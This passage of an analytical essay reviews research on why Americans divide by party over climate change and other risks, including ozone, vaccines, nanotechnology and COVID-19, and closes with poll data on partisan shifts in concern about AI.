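Campbell and Adrienne Kafka have since argued that the effect measured in a one-time experiment builds up when people keep hearing about a problem together with the same remedy. They call this solution spillover, according to a newsletter post about their work, Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*. People who dislike the remedy come to see the problem as unimportant, even if they still accept that it exists. People who like the remedy may instead insist that the problem is urgent, which the newsletter calls solution attraction.

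The history of the climate divide partly fits this idea. The parties agreed in 1990, before any serious national limit on emissions had come to a vote, and Republican belief fell fastest around the time of the Waxman-Markey bill. Solution attraction, unlike the doubt campaigns, might also help explain why Democrats became more convinced before 2008.

But Republican belief in climate change did not fall comparably when the Senate voted on the McCain-Lieberman cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005. Those bills had a prominent Republican sponsor and less chance of becoming law, so Republicans may have felt less threatened by them. Solution aversion probably occurs only when people both dislike a remedy and expect it to happen. In 2009, Republican voters also learned about cap and trade from Republican politicians who opposed it.

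### The insurance argument

None of these experiments gave Republicans and Democrats the tail-risk argument, that it is worth insuring against an unlikely disaster. The claim that such arguments polarize people is therefore an inference from experiments with other messages.

Solution aversion is one reason to expect catastrophe warnings to polarize people. A worse possible disaster seems to justify a larger remedy, so a warning of ruin should alarm opponents of regulation more than a warning of moderate damage. The drop in policy support among doubters who saw the gloomy message also suggests that such warnings polarize. But the words "crisis" and "emergency" did not set off a conservative backlash in Feldman and Hart's experiment, and party made no visible difference in Howe's.

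The insurance argument also requires a doubter to concede less than most climate warnings do. He can still think a catastrophe probably won't happen, and he doesn't have to admit that the other party was right. But he does have to agree to pay the premium, and he may suspect that the people selling the policy invented the risk.

A direct test could give half the participants from each party a prediction of likely, moderate damage and the other half a warning of unlikely ruin, then ask how much they would pay to reduce the danger. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the parties' reactions would take about 3,200 people in each of the four groups, or 12,800 in all. A study that size is feasible, since *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans. A fuller version would also vary the remedy, because people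 might accept an insurance argument for a sea wall but reject the same argument for a carbon tax.

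## Which attempts to narrow the divide have worked?

Researchers have tried to bring Republicans closer to Democrats on climate change by using speakers Republicans trust, telling people how many scientists agree that humans are causing it, and appealing to conservative values. Some of these attempts raised Republican belief in human-caused warming, but narrowing the partisan gap is harder because a message that persuades Republicans often persuades Democrats too.

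### Speaking against one's own side

An unexpected messenger is a speaker from a group that people expect to oppose the message. Carl's case shows why people might believe such a speaker. He was 53 percent sure of the danger after the scientists' warning. Suppose he thinks a Democratic senator would call climate change dangerous 95 percent of the time if it were and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing a Democrat say it should make him only 54 percent sure. A Republican senator risks his career by saying the same thing, so Carl might think a Republican would say it 20 percent of the time if the danger is real and 2 percent of the time if it isn't. Hearing it from a Republican should make Carl 92 percent sure.

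Benegal and Scruggs (2018) give much the same explanation, that a Republican who accepts climate science takes a rare and potentially risky position. In their experiment, 1,338 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read an article in which Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, dismissed human-caused warming. Everyone except a control group also read a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. All three corrections cited the same United Nations report and ended with the same sentence about deferring to the experts, which Chris Christie, the Republican governor of New Jersey, had once said.

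The Republicans' correction was the most likely to persuade people that scientists agree and that they are right, though the size of the effect depended on the reader's party. A pilot study of 969 people in April 2015 gives a rough idea of that size. The table shows Republicans' average agreement, from 1 to 10, after reading a Republican senator's denial and one of the corrections.

| Who corrected the senator | Climate change exists | Human activity affects it |
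|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Democratic politicians | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Republican politicians | 7.6 | 6.2 |

The Republicans' correction raised belief that climate change exists by 1.2 points, about half a standard deviation, which is a lot for a paragraph of text. But the politicians in the pilot used their own words, so the wording may have mattered as well as the speaker, and each row of the table is based on only 46 to 64 Republican participants. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reports that the politicians outperformed scientists, but in the pilot the difference between the politicians and the scientists was small enough to be chance, as was the rise in belief in human causes.

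About a third of the pilot's narrowing on the question of human causes was unwelcome, because it came from Democrats being less sure that humans are causing climate change. Democrats who read the Republicans' correction were 0.4 points less sure than those who read none. Those who read a correction from their own side were equally unsure, so the Republican speakers probably weren't the cause.

When a politician issues a warning that goes against his party's views, others are more likely to believe him, but his own side may disown him. Carl gave the Republican senator's warning so much weight because he assumed the senator thought like other Republicans. If a radio host convinces him that the senator has gone over to the liberals, Carl will expect the senator to issue warnings whether or not they are true, and Carl's estimate will fall back to about 54 percent. Each new warning also makes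 the host's claim more believable, so an unexpected messenger may become less persuasive the more often he speaks. Bob Inglis's defeat in 2010 was partly a case of a party disowning such a politician.

### A month of advertisements

Inglis was more useful to climate campaigners after his defeat. In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale put him in online videos with Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian who teaches at Texas Tech University; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank. Keys talked about the threat of rising seas to military bases. None of the four held elected office, so they risked less by speaking out than a sitting Republican senator would have.

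According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarizes research for reporters, Goldberg and colleagues randomly chose ZIP codes in two competitive congressional districts, near St. Louis and Atlanta, and showed the videos there for a month through Facebook, YouTube and banner ads. People there received an average of about seven videos. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them from areas without the videos.

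| Belief after the campaign | Republicans, without and with videos (%) | Democrats, without and with videos (%) | Gap, without and with videos (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33, 40 | 87, 93 | 54, 53 |
| Humans are causing it | 19, 29 | 76, 85 | 57, 56 |
| It will harm future generations | 25, 41 | Not given | – |

The campaign seems to have persuaded Republicans, but it hardly changed the partisan gap on the first two beliefs because Democrats moved almost as much. The gap may have narrowed on harm to future generations, where Republicans moved most and The Journalist's Resource mentions no gain among Democrats.

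The estimates are rough. The second survey included 540 Republicans. If half of them lived in areas with the videos, the margin of error on each Republican difference is seven or eight points, so the 7-point rise in belief that warming is real could be due to chance, and the 10-point rise in belief in human causes is only just outside the margin. The true margins are probably wider, since the researchers randomized ZIP codes rather than individuals, and neighbors tend to resemble each other.

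The experiment is still the best test of unexpected messengers, because people saw the videos alongside the other posts in their feeds, including some that contradicted them. But the results may not carry over to safe Republican districts. Goldberg thinks people in politically mixed areas are easier to persuade because they are used to hearing other views. The campaign also targeted conservatives with moderate views on climate, according to Grist. The researchers helped make the videos, and they didn't measure how long the effects lasted.

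### The Pope's encyclical

In June 2015 Pope Francis issued *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that cited the scientific consensus on climate change and called action a moral imperative. He seemed well placed to persuade conservative Catholics because, like most Republicans, he opposed abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) drew on telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, about half of them interviewed shortly before Pope Francis released his 2015 encyclical on climate change and half shortly after. Conservatives who had heard of the encyclical were less concerned about climate change than conservatives who hadn't, while liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals. Catholics showed the same pattern as everyone else. Conservative Catholics who knew about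 the encyclical also rated the Pope as less credible on climate than those who didn't.

The evidence that the encyclical backfired is mixed, although people often cite this study as proof. The differences it found were small, and people with strong views on climate are more likely to notice climate news, so the encyclical may not have caused them. Li and colleagues checked by interviewing 602 people before and after the release. The 175 who heard of the encyclical between interviews didn't become significantly more polarized about climate, although a sample that small could miss a modest effect. People did again adjust their view of the Pope's credibility to fit their politics.

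The Pope's loss of credibility is therefore the better-supported finding. A later analysis, summarized by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), also concluded that whether people accepted the encyclical's message depended on how credible they found the Pope, and that conservative ideology reduced his credibility.

Catholic Republican politicians had made it easy to discount Pope Francis. Jeb Bush, then running for president, said he didn't get his economic policy from the Pope, and former senator Rick Santorum said the Church should leave science to scientists. Conservative radio hosts called the Pope's criticism of capitalism Marxist. If Carl already thought of Francis as a critic of free markets, a letter blaming markets for environmental damage would surprise him about as little as a Democratic senator's speech.

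Few American Catholics heard about the Pope's climate encyclical at Mass, where his authority was strongest. In a July 2015 survey that Li and colleagues cite, 40 percent of American Catholics knew of the encyclical, and 23 percent of those had heard about it at Mass, or about one American Catholic in eleven. Many of the others who knew of it probably heard about it from the news, which also carried the politicians' replies. Catholics' concern about climate seemed to rise when the Pope visited the United States a few months later, and Li and colleagues suggest that the coverage may have become less contentious by then.

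### Telling people that scientists agree

The standard consensus message is that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. According to the gateway belief model, learning this makes people more likely to believe that humans are causing climate change and to worry about it, which in turn makes them more likely to support action. The model's main proponents, Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and Edward Maibach, argued in 2018 that scientific agreement can neutralize the politicization of facts.

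Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition predicts that people will dismiss experts who threaten their values. In 2016 he pointed out that climate advocates had been publicizing the scientific consensus for more than ten years and that studies of this approach had mixed results. The approach could also fail for reasons unrelated to identity. Someone who thinks the same funding pressures affect all climate scientists will learn little more from a thousand of them agreeing than from hearing one.

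*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* is the broadest study of this approach so far. Before seeing any message, participants estimated on average that 85 percent of climate scientists agreed. The consensus message corrected these estimates by 0.47 standard deviations compared with a control group. It raised participants' own belief that people are causing climate change by 0.10 standard deviations, belief that it is happening by 0.06, and worry by 0.05. It had no convincing effect on support for public action. Two earlier analyses that pooled other experiments also found a moderate effect on people's estimates of agreement and small effects on their own beliefs.

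These results go against the prediction that the message would widen the divide, since it worked at least as well on right-leaning participants. They also give Kahan some support, because people learned what scientists think without changing their own minds very much. Only 362 participants were American, and the sample was better educated than the general public, so the study provides little evidence about Republicans.

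Real audiences also hear attacks on the science. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an American experiment in which a message politicizing the science undermined the effect of a consensus statement for nearly all partisans. Among knowledgeable Republicans, party identity could also limit the statement's effect. Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* that many studies of consensus messages fail to isolate the effect of the consensus itself.

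*Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested the message at people's doors, where research assistants read a script to 158 Americans in brief conversations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, an experiment with two groups of 79 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over four times the effect on belief in the 27-country test. The experiment suggests that the message can work in person, but it probably overestimates the effect.

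### Appealing to conservative values

If Republicans resist climate warnings because the warnings seem to threaten their values, campaigners might do better to present climate policy as serving those values. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet predicted in 2009 that reframing the issue through trusted media and opinion leaders could produce the public engagement that policy needed (quoted in McCright 2016). An influential 2012 study led by Paul Bain seemed to confirm that reframing worked, at least on people who denied climate change, when messages emphasized economic development or a more caring community.

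Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, deliberately used wording very similar to Bain's. In two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans, participants read that climate policy would reduce climate risks, help the economy, build communities or improve health. The reason they read made no consistent difference to their support for policy or willingness to act, whether overall, among skeptics or within each party. The largest effects among skeptics were negative, though not statistically significant. Bernauer and McGrath concluded that policymakers should keep climate risk as their main argument.

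They suggest that most Americans have already heard so many arguments about climate that one more paragraph has little effect, and that journals tend not to publish studies that find no effect, which makes the earlier successes look more typical than they are. But their experiments couldn't detect small effects. If they divided participants evenly among the four reasons, each group had about 200 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations but not one of 0.10.

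Health, jobs and community also aren't especially conservative values, so these experiments are a weak test of whether appeals to conservative values work. The evidence on more conservative arguments is mixed. Severson and Coleman found that appeals to science and economic fairness raised overall support for climate policy, while arguments from religion and economic efficiency didn't. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* found in 2025 that messages tailored to American conservatives didn't change their trust in scientists. But in Campbell and Kay's experiments, Republicans accepted the science more readily when the remedy was friendly to free markets.

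The most encouraging recent result comes from a megastudy of 17 interventions by Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026). One intervention described America's landscapes as pure and sacred and called for their protection. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that it motivated Republicans to take financial actions such as donating. So did a message with no conservative theme, which told people that collective action had worked before and would make them feel good. When researchers test 17 messages on several outcomes, a few can do well by luck, so the result for the purity message needs to be replicated. It also doesn't show whether the message brought the parties closer to agreement about the danger.

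An appeal to shared values can fail when it mentions climate change. Petrovic, Madrigano and Zaval found that conservatives were less likely to agree that air pollution is harmful when the message mentioned human-caused climate change. A health argument would apparently work better with conservatives if it left out climate, but then it wouldn't narrow the divide over climate.

### Small effects and a wide gap

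In Pew's 2026 figures, 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans say the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. If acceptance follows a bell curve within each party and people say yes above some point on the scale, the party averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. The consensus message's effect of 0.10 standard deviations would raise the Republican share from 21 to about 24 percent. Even if Democrats didn't move, the gap would shrink only from 54 points to 51.

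The Yale videos did better, with a 10-point rise in Republican belief in human causes. The share of Republicans who told Gallup that the effects of warming had begun fell by 13 points between 2008 and 2010, so a month of advertisements may be able to reverse most of a fall of that size, at least for a while and among conservatives with middling views. But belief in human causes was also 9 points higher among Democrats in the areas with the videos, and the gap can't close unless Republicans gain much more than Democrats. The Climate Advocacy Lab, a network for campaigners, summarizes a review of climate persuasion experiments that found Democrats and Republicans about equally persuadable. If that is right, a message that reaches both parties will usually raise belief without bringing them closer, unless so many Democrats already agree that few are left to persuade.

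All the experiments in that review showed people a message only once. Consensus messages measurably change people's estimates of scientific agreement days and weeks later, but their other effects are weaker, and the divide grew over decades.

John Zaller's model suggests that later dismissive messages can outweigh the effect of Inglis's videos. The Republican in the earlier example remembered four worrying things and six dismissive ones, so her doubt was 60 percent. If she accepts two of the videos, it falls to 50 percent. If she then hears and accepts one dismissive remark a month for a year, it rises to 75 percent. Without the videos it would have risen to 82 percent, but a pollster who interviewed her a year after the campaign would still find her more doubtful than she was before it.

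A brief partisan cue can also reduce support for a climate policy. The Green New Deal is a Democratic proposal to combine climate policy with social and economic programs. In *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, an experiment with 1,203 residents of the rural western United States, McConnell found that attaching the name to such a policy lowered support for it by 9.1 points, about as much as a month of videos had raised Republican belief in human causes.

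To find out whether persuasion lasts, researchers would have to interview the same Republicans over a year or more after a campaign, and compare those who kept receiving messages with those who received them for only a month. Goldberg and colleagues interviewed different people before and after their campaign, so even with later interviews they couldn't have tracked how any one person's views changed.

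## Why did other risks and other countries divide less?

Once the parties had divided over climate, even successful campaigns moved Republicans by only a few points and often moved Democrats just as far. But most dangers never divide the parties. Americans don't split by party over artificial sweeteners or magnetic fields from power lines, although either could have set critics of industry against its defenders. A Cultural Cognition Project post argues that researchers who study only the disputed risks will never understand the disputes. For example, even if every bitterly contested danger involves a costly regulation, we can't conclude that the cost causes the conflict until we know how many costly regulations passed with little dispute.

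### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that CFCs were helping to deplete the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The evidence was still uncertain, but by 1978 the United States had taken steps to ban CFCs in aerosols. In 1985 scientists produced firmer evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit production. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican who had campaigned against regulation, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously.

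Warnings about CFCs blamed industry for harming the public and included calls for government limits on what companies could sell. Hierarchical individualists therefore had the same reasons to reject them as they later had to reject warnings about greenhouse gases. Some chemical companies and government officials attacked the evidence, but almost no popular movement of ozone doubters formed.

Replacing CFCs to protect the ozone layer was much cheaper than cutting carbon emissions. Companies were already developing substitutes, and nobody had to drive less or pay more for electricity. The ozone case therefore fits the explanations based on dislike of remedies and on industry money better than one based on values alone.

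The same pattern held in September 2022, when the Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal treaty by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor, even though the parties were far apart on climate. The amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced many CFCs and are powerful greenhouse gases. American manufacturers wanted it because they were ready to sell the next generation of replacements.

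But Democrats and Republicans were still equally worried about global warming in 1990, so their agreement over ozone in 1987 may have been due more to the period than to the remedy. Party leaders and the main manufacturers also came to agree. One case can't show which of these mattered most.

### Two vaccines against cancer

Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV in the cervix. In the 1990s the Centers for Disease Control recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B. State health officials added the vaccine to school requirements with no political controversy. In 2006 the agency recommended an HPV vaccine for girls of 11 and 12. Dozens of states considered requiring it, and all but one rejected the idea.

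Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, blames the way Merck introduced its HPV vaccine. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, explain that Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration for a fast-track review, which the agency reserves for treatments of serious diseases. Only women were known to face a serious enough danger from HPV, so the application covered only them, and the press was soon writing about a "promiscuity" vaccine.

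Merck then paid Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, to lobby state legislatures for school mandates. Merck also agreed to contribute to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered schools to require the vaccine. Reporters found out about the contributions, the legislature repealed Perry's order before anyone was vaccinated under it, and Merck gave up lobbying.

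Kahan thinks Merck hurried to capture the market before GlaxoSmithKline could win approval for a rival vaccine. If Merck had waited about three years, he argues, the agency would have approved both vaccines for both sexes, and health boards would have handled the school requirements out of public view. Most parents would have first heard of the vaccine from a pediatrician they had chosen and trusted.

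About 90 percent of children were vaccinated against hepatitis B while legislatures fought over the HPV vaccine. By 2013, only 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the HPV series. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that political conflict reduced vaccination. Many states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school and almost none required the HPV vaccine, and a requirement would raise vaccination even without political conflict.

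Kahan's experiments are better evidence. People with opposing worldviews moved further apart on the HPV vaccine after reading balanced information about it. But they all gave great weight to public health experts' views, and they would probably have followed the experts to the same conclusion if they had seen no signs of a conflict between groups.

This supports cultural cognition, though a danger has to become a symbol of group conflict before worldviews divide people over it. Solution aversion also fits, because groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval if states didn't mandate it. Perry's failure is some evidence against the elite-cue theory, since he was popular with the religious right and still couldn't win support for the order. But anyone who knew about Merck's money had a good reason to ignore his endorsement.

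The vaccines also differ in ways that Merck didn't control. Hepatitis B can pass from mother to child at birth, so doctors can recommend the vaccine for babies without mentioning teenage sex. Waiting three years would also have left some girls unprotected.

The agreement over hepatitis B didn't last either, which shows that a quiet introduction can delay a fight without preventing it. In December 2025 a federal panel chosen by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, voted to stop recommending the vaccine for every newborn.

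### New technologies that stayed out of party politics

Many Americans doubt that genetically modified food is safe, although most scientists think it is, but the General Social Survey showed that political views make little difference to opinions about it. If worldviews alone could divide Americans, they should have done so here, because large companies developed the food, critics accuse them of putting profit ahead of safety, and the usual demand is for more regulation.

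A plausible reason is that the parties' leaders never took opposite sides. Politicians of both parties represent farm states, and in 2016 members of both parties voted for a national law on labeling genetically modified food. The case therefore favors the elite-cue theory, and it shows that the public can reject a scientific finding without dividing by party. But it can't show that a fight between leaders would have divided the public, because no such fight took place.

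Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology tested how opinion about a new technology might divide. Nanotechnology means making materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American government to regulate it, after an official asked the university what a nanoparticle was.

That same month, Braman, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,862 American adults for *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). About 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatments for disease, and one on dangers, such as particles that might harm people who breathed them in. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh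 risks).

| Group | Average with the definition only | Average after balanced information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Among people who saw only the definition of nanotechnology, more than 80 percent had heard little or nothing about it before, although almost nine in ten had an opinion. The worldview groups hardly differed among these people, but among those who had read the two paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were clearly more positive than egalitarian communitarians. No politician or activist had told them what to think, so the experiment is good evidence that values can divide people without such cues.

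The experiment also gave reason to doubt that people would welcome nanotechnology once they knew more about it. Among those who had already heard something about it, 81 percent expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the first group was also less worried about mad cow disease, pornography and gay marriage, which knowledge of nanotechnology can't explain. They were disproportionately educated white men with individualist values, who tend to worry less about most of the risks people were asked about.

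The effect was small. After reading the information, the two opposing groups differed by 0.24 points on a scale three points long, or 8 percent of its length. In the 2012 survey of climate opinion, similar groups differed by more than 40 percent of the scale's length. If the 350 readers were split evenly among the four combinations of worldview, each had fewer than 90. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only movement in the predicted direction and make statistical significance easier to reach.

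Party mattered even less, and the split between Republicans and Democrats in the table wasn't statistically significant. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, did report a significant party split in an earlier poll, which questioned the same people before and after they learned more about nanotechnology. A version of the December experiment appeared in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

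Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe two follow-up studies. In one, people read the arguments attributed to fictional experts. They tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. Their views moved closer together when experts with values like theirs appeared on both sides.

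The other follow-up varied which use of nanotechnology people read about. Reading about consumer goods made nanotechnology look safer to individualists and more dangerous to egalitarians and communitarians, while reading about pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Descriptions of how it could protect people from arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons backfired, making nanotechnology seem riskier.

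Kahan and Rejeski thought nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, although they said the right communication might prevent this. So far it hasn't become a party issue. One reason may be that few people have read anything like the two paragraphs used in the experiment. The experiment shows how people respond to information researchers give them, but outside the laboratory, politicians and journalists first have to decide that a subject is worth their attention.

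### COVID-19

Politicians turned their attention to COVID-19 almost immediately. According to Ohio State News' *Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19* (2020), Green, Edgerton and colleagues collected all 30,887 tweets that members of Congress posted about the virus between January 17 and March 31 for their paper *Elusive consensus* (2020). They trained software to guess each author's party from the text and date, and it was right 76 percent of the time.

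For comparison, a program that always guessed "Democrat" would have been right almost two thirds of the time, since Democrats sent nearly twice as many of these tweets as Republicans, according to Scientific American. But the parties did use different words. Democrats often wrote "health" and "testing", and Republicans favored "together", "China" and "business". A separate Pew Research Center count also found that Democrats in Congress tweeted more about the virus in February and early March.

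The two parties' language was similar at first and differed most in mid-February, about a month before states began ordering people to stay home. Dislike of lockdowns therefore can't have caused the early split among politicians, though it may have widened the later one among voters. Because the virus was new, no one had time to prepare a campaign to spread doubt.

The paper says, in a passage quoted by ZME Science, that the leaders' messages "correspond with" the public's partisan divide. This fits the elite-cue theory but doesn't show that the tweets caused the divide. The first large outbreaks were in heavily Democratic cities such as Seattle and New York, so Democrats may have worried more partly because they lived closer to the danger. Most Americans also heard far more from President Trump and television than from their representative's Twitter account. Heseltine's *Polarizing Online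 Elite Rhetoric at the Federal, State, and Local Level* analyzed more than four million posts by officials up to September 2022 and found that federal officials were less likely to post about the pandemic, so Congress may be a poor guide to what people heard from government.

### Is the American divide unusual?

In the spring of 2016, researchers asked 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories about their politics, their values and whether humans were causing climate change. The table shows how strongly doubt correlated with right-wing politics, hierarchical values and individualist values.

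| Place | Right-wing politics | Hierarchical values | Individualist values |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Germany | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| India | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Average of the 24 places outside the U.S. | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

People's position between left and right accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in doubt in the United States (0.44 squared), but less than 1 percent in Britain. The United States was the only country where doubt was reliably linked to all five of the study's measures, which also included belief in conspiracies and a scale from liberal to conservative. About three quarters of all the links the researchers tested were too weak to distinguish from zero.

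Conservative values evidently don't lead people to doubt climate science in every country. Like the weak European results, this is consistent with Kahan's theory but not with a simpler version in which individualists everywhere resist warnings that call for regulation.

Doubt about climate change was more strongly linked to right-wing politics in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. These countries tend to have bigger fossil fuel companies, which have more reason to fund doubt, and citizens who would have to give up more to cut emissions. Australia and the United States also had prominent right-wing leaders who fought climate policy. Industry funding, the sacrifices required and political leaders could each explain the pattern, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

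The samples were also small, with about 160 people per country after the researchers dropped those who failed an attention check, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. The American correlation for right-wing politics was not reliably higher than the Australian one. Questions written in English may have worked less well in translation, which would weaken the correlations elsewhere. But the American correlations were also stronger than the average for five other English-speaking countries on four of the five measures.

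The effect of education also varies by country. Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2020), in *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs*, studied whether the funnel pattern appears outside the United States. In highly developed countries, education went with stronger belief in climate change on the left but had little or no link to it on the right. PsyPost (2020) reports that education went with weaker belief on the right in only a few of these countries, including the United States. In most of the countries studied, more education seemed to strengthen belief.

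If learning more science made conservatives better at defending their group, we would expect education to widen the gap between left and right on climate wherever there are educated conservatives. This pattern is rare, which suggests that education widens the gap where climate has already become a political fight. Michael Tesler's evidence from the 1990s also suggests this. But years of schooling are a rough measure of scientific knowledge, and rich countries differ from poor ones in far more than their politics.

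Poland is harder for the elite-cue theory to explain. Polish research has found that officials there treated environmentalism as a left-wing cause, with little effect on the public. Małgorzata Kossowska told Science in Poland that, in data from 2016, education shaped Polish climate opinion and political views played only a small part. Perhaps many voters follow officials' positions only when the officials also make the issue prominent.

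### Britain's long agreement

Britain shows that climate policy can win support from both major parties when conservative leaders issue the warnings. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister who had trained as a chemist, warned the United Nations about greenhouse gases in 1989. Only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the Labour government's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set binding limits on emissions. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government tightened the target to net zero emissions by 2050.

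Britons' left-right politics barely predicted whether they doubted climate science in 2016, as we would expect if voters follow their leaders. But it had also been fairly easy for British leaders to agree. The coal industry had been shrinking for decades, so fewer companies and workers had a reason to resist. Much of the fall in emissions came from replacing coal in power stations, which most households hardly noticed, while later cuts would affect how people heat their homes and what they drive.

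Agreement among British party leaders weakened in 2025. In March the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, said Britain couldn't reach net zero by 2050 without making people poorer, and in October she promised to repeal the 2008 Climate Change Act. Reform UK, a right-wing party that had overtaken the Conservatives in the polls, also opposed net zero. Badenoch objected to the cost of the policy, not to the science, which fits solution aversion better than it fits a doubt campaign.

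Britain is now a natural test of the elite-cue theory. If the theory is right, Conservative voters who follow politics closely should become more doubtful about climate policy after 2025, and perhaps later about the science. If the politicians were following their voters, the doubts should have started earlier. Researchers would have to survey the same people every year to distinguish voters who changed their minds from those who moved to Reform UK.

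## Are Americans dividing by party over AI risk?

Until 2025, Republicans were more worried about artificial intelligence than Democrats were, but by the autumn of 2026 Democrats were more worried in most national polls. The gaps were still much smaller than those on climate, and on a few questions the parties hardly differed.

### A gap that changed sides

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

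| Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| 2022 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| 2024 | 46 | 55 | −9 |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| 2026 | 56 | 49 | 7 |

(A minus sign means that Republicans were more concerned.)

The national share expressing concern was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, because a 10-point rise among Democrats cancelled out a 10-point fall among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed. Similarly, in the autumn of 1997, strong partisans moved apart on climate while the national average stayed the same.

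The parties switched places between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, dates the change more precisely because he has surveyed 11 people a day since April 2024, for a total of 8,551 by the end of May 2026. Republicans have, on average, supported further AI development more than Democrats have since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that partisans may support a powerful technology more when their party is in power. His monthly figures are rough because each is based on about 330 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys.

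Other researchers found the same reversal. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45 to 56 percent. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent by February 2026. Among Democrats it rose from 54 to 74 percent.

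If opinion about AI depends on who is president, it behaves more like opinion about the economy than opinion about climate. The party with the more favorable view of the economy has tended to change when the White House changed hands, but Democrats were more worried than Republicans about warming under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. If AI follows the economic pattern, a Democratic president might make Democrats less worried about it and Republicans more worried.

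Democrats and Republicans now differ in how much they trust AI companies. In 2024, about 60 percent of each party had little or no confidence that the companies would use AI responsibly. By 2026, the share was 65 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. Voters may have been reacting to the companies' closeness to President Trump, and that association could outlast his presidency.

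### Fourteen answers, from 2 points to 30

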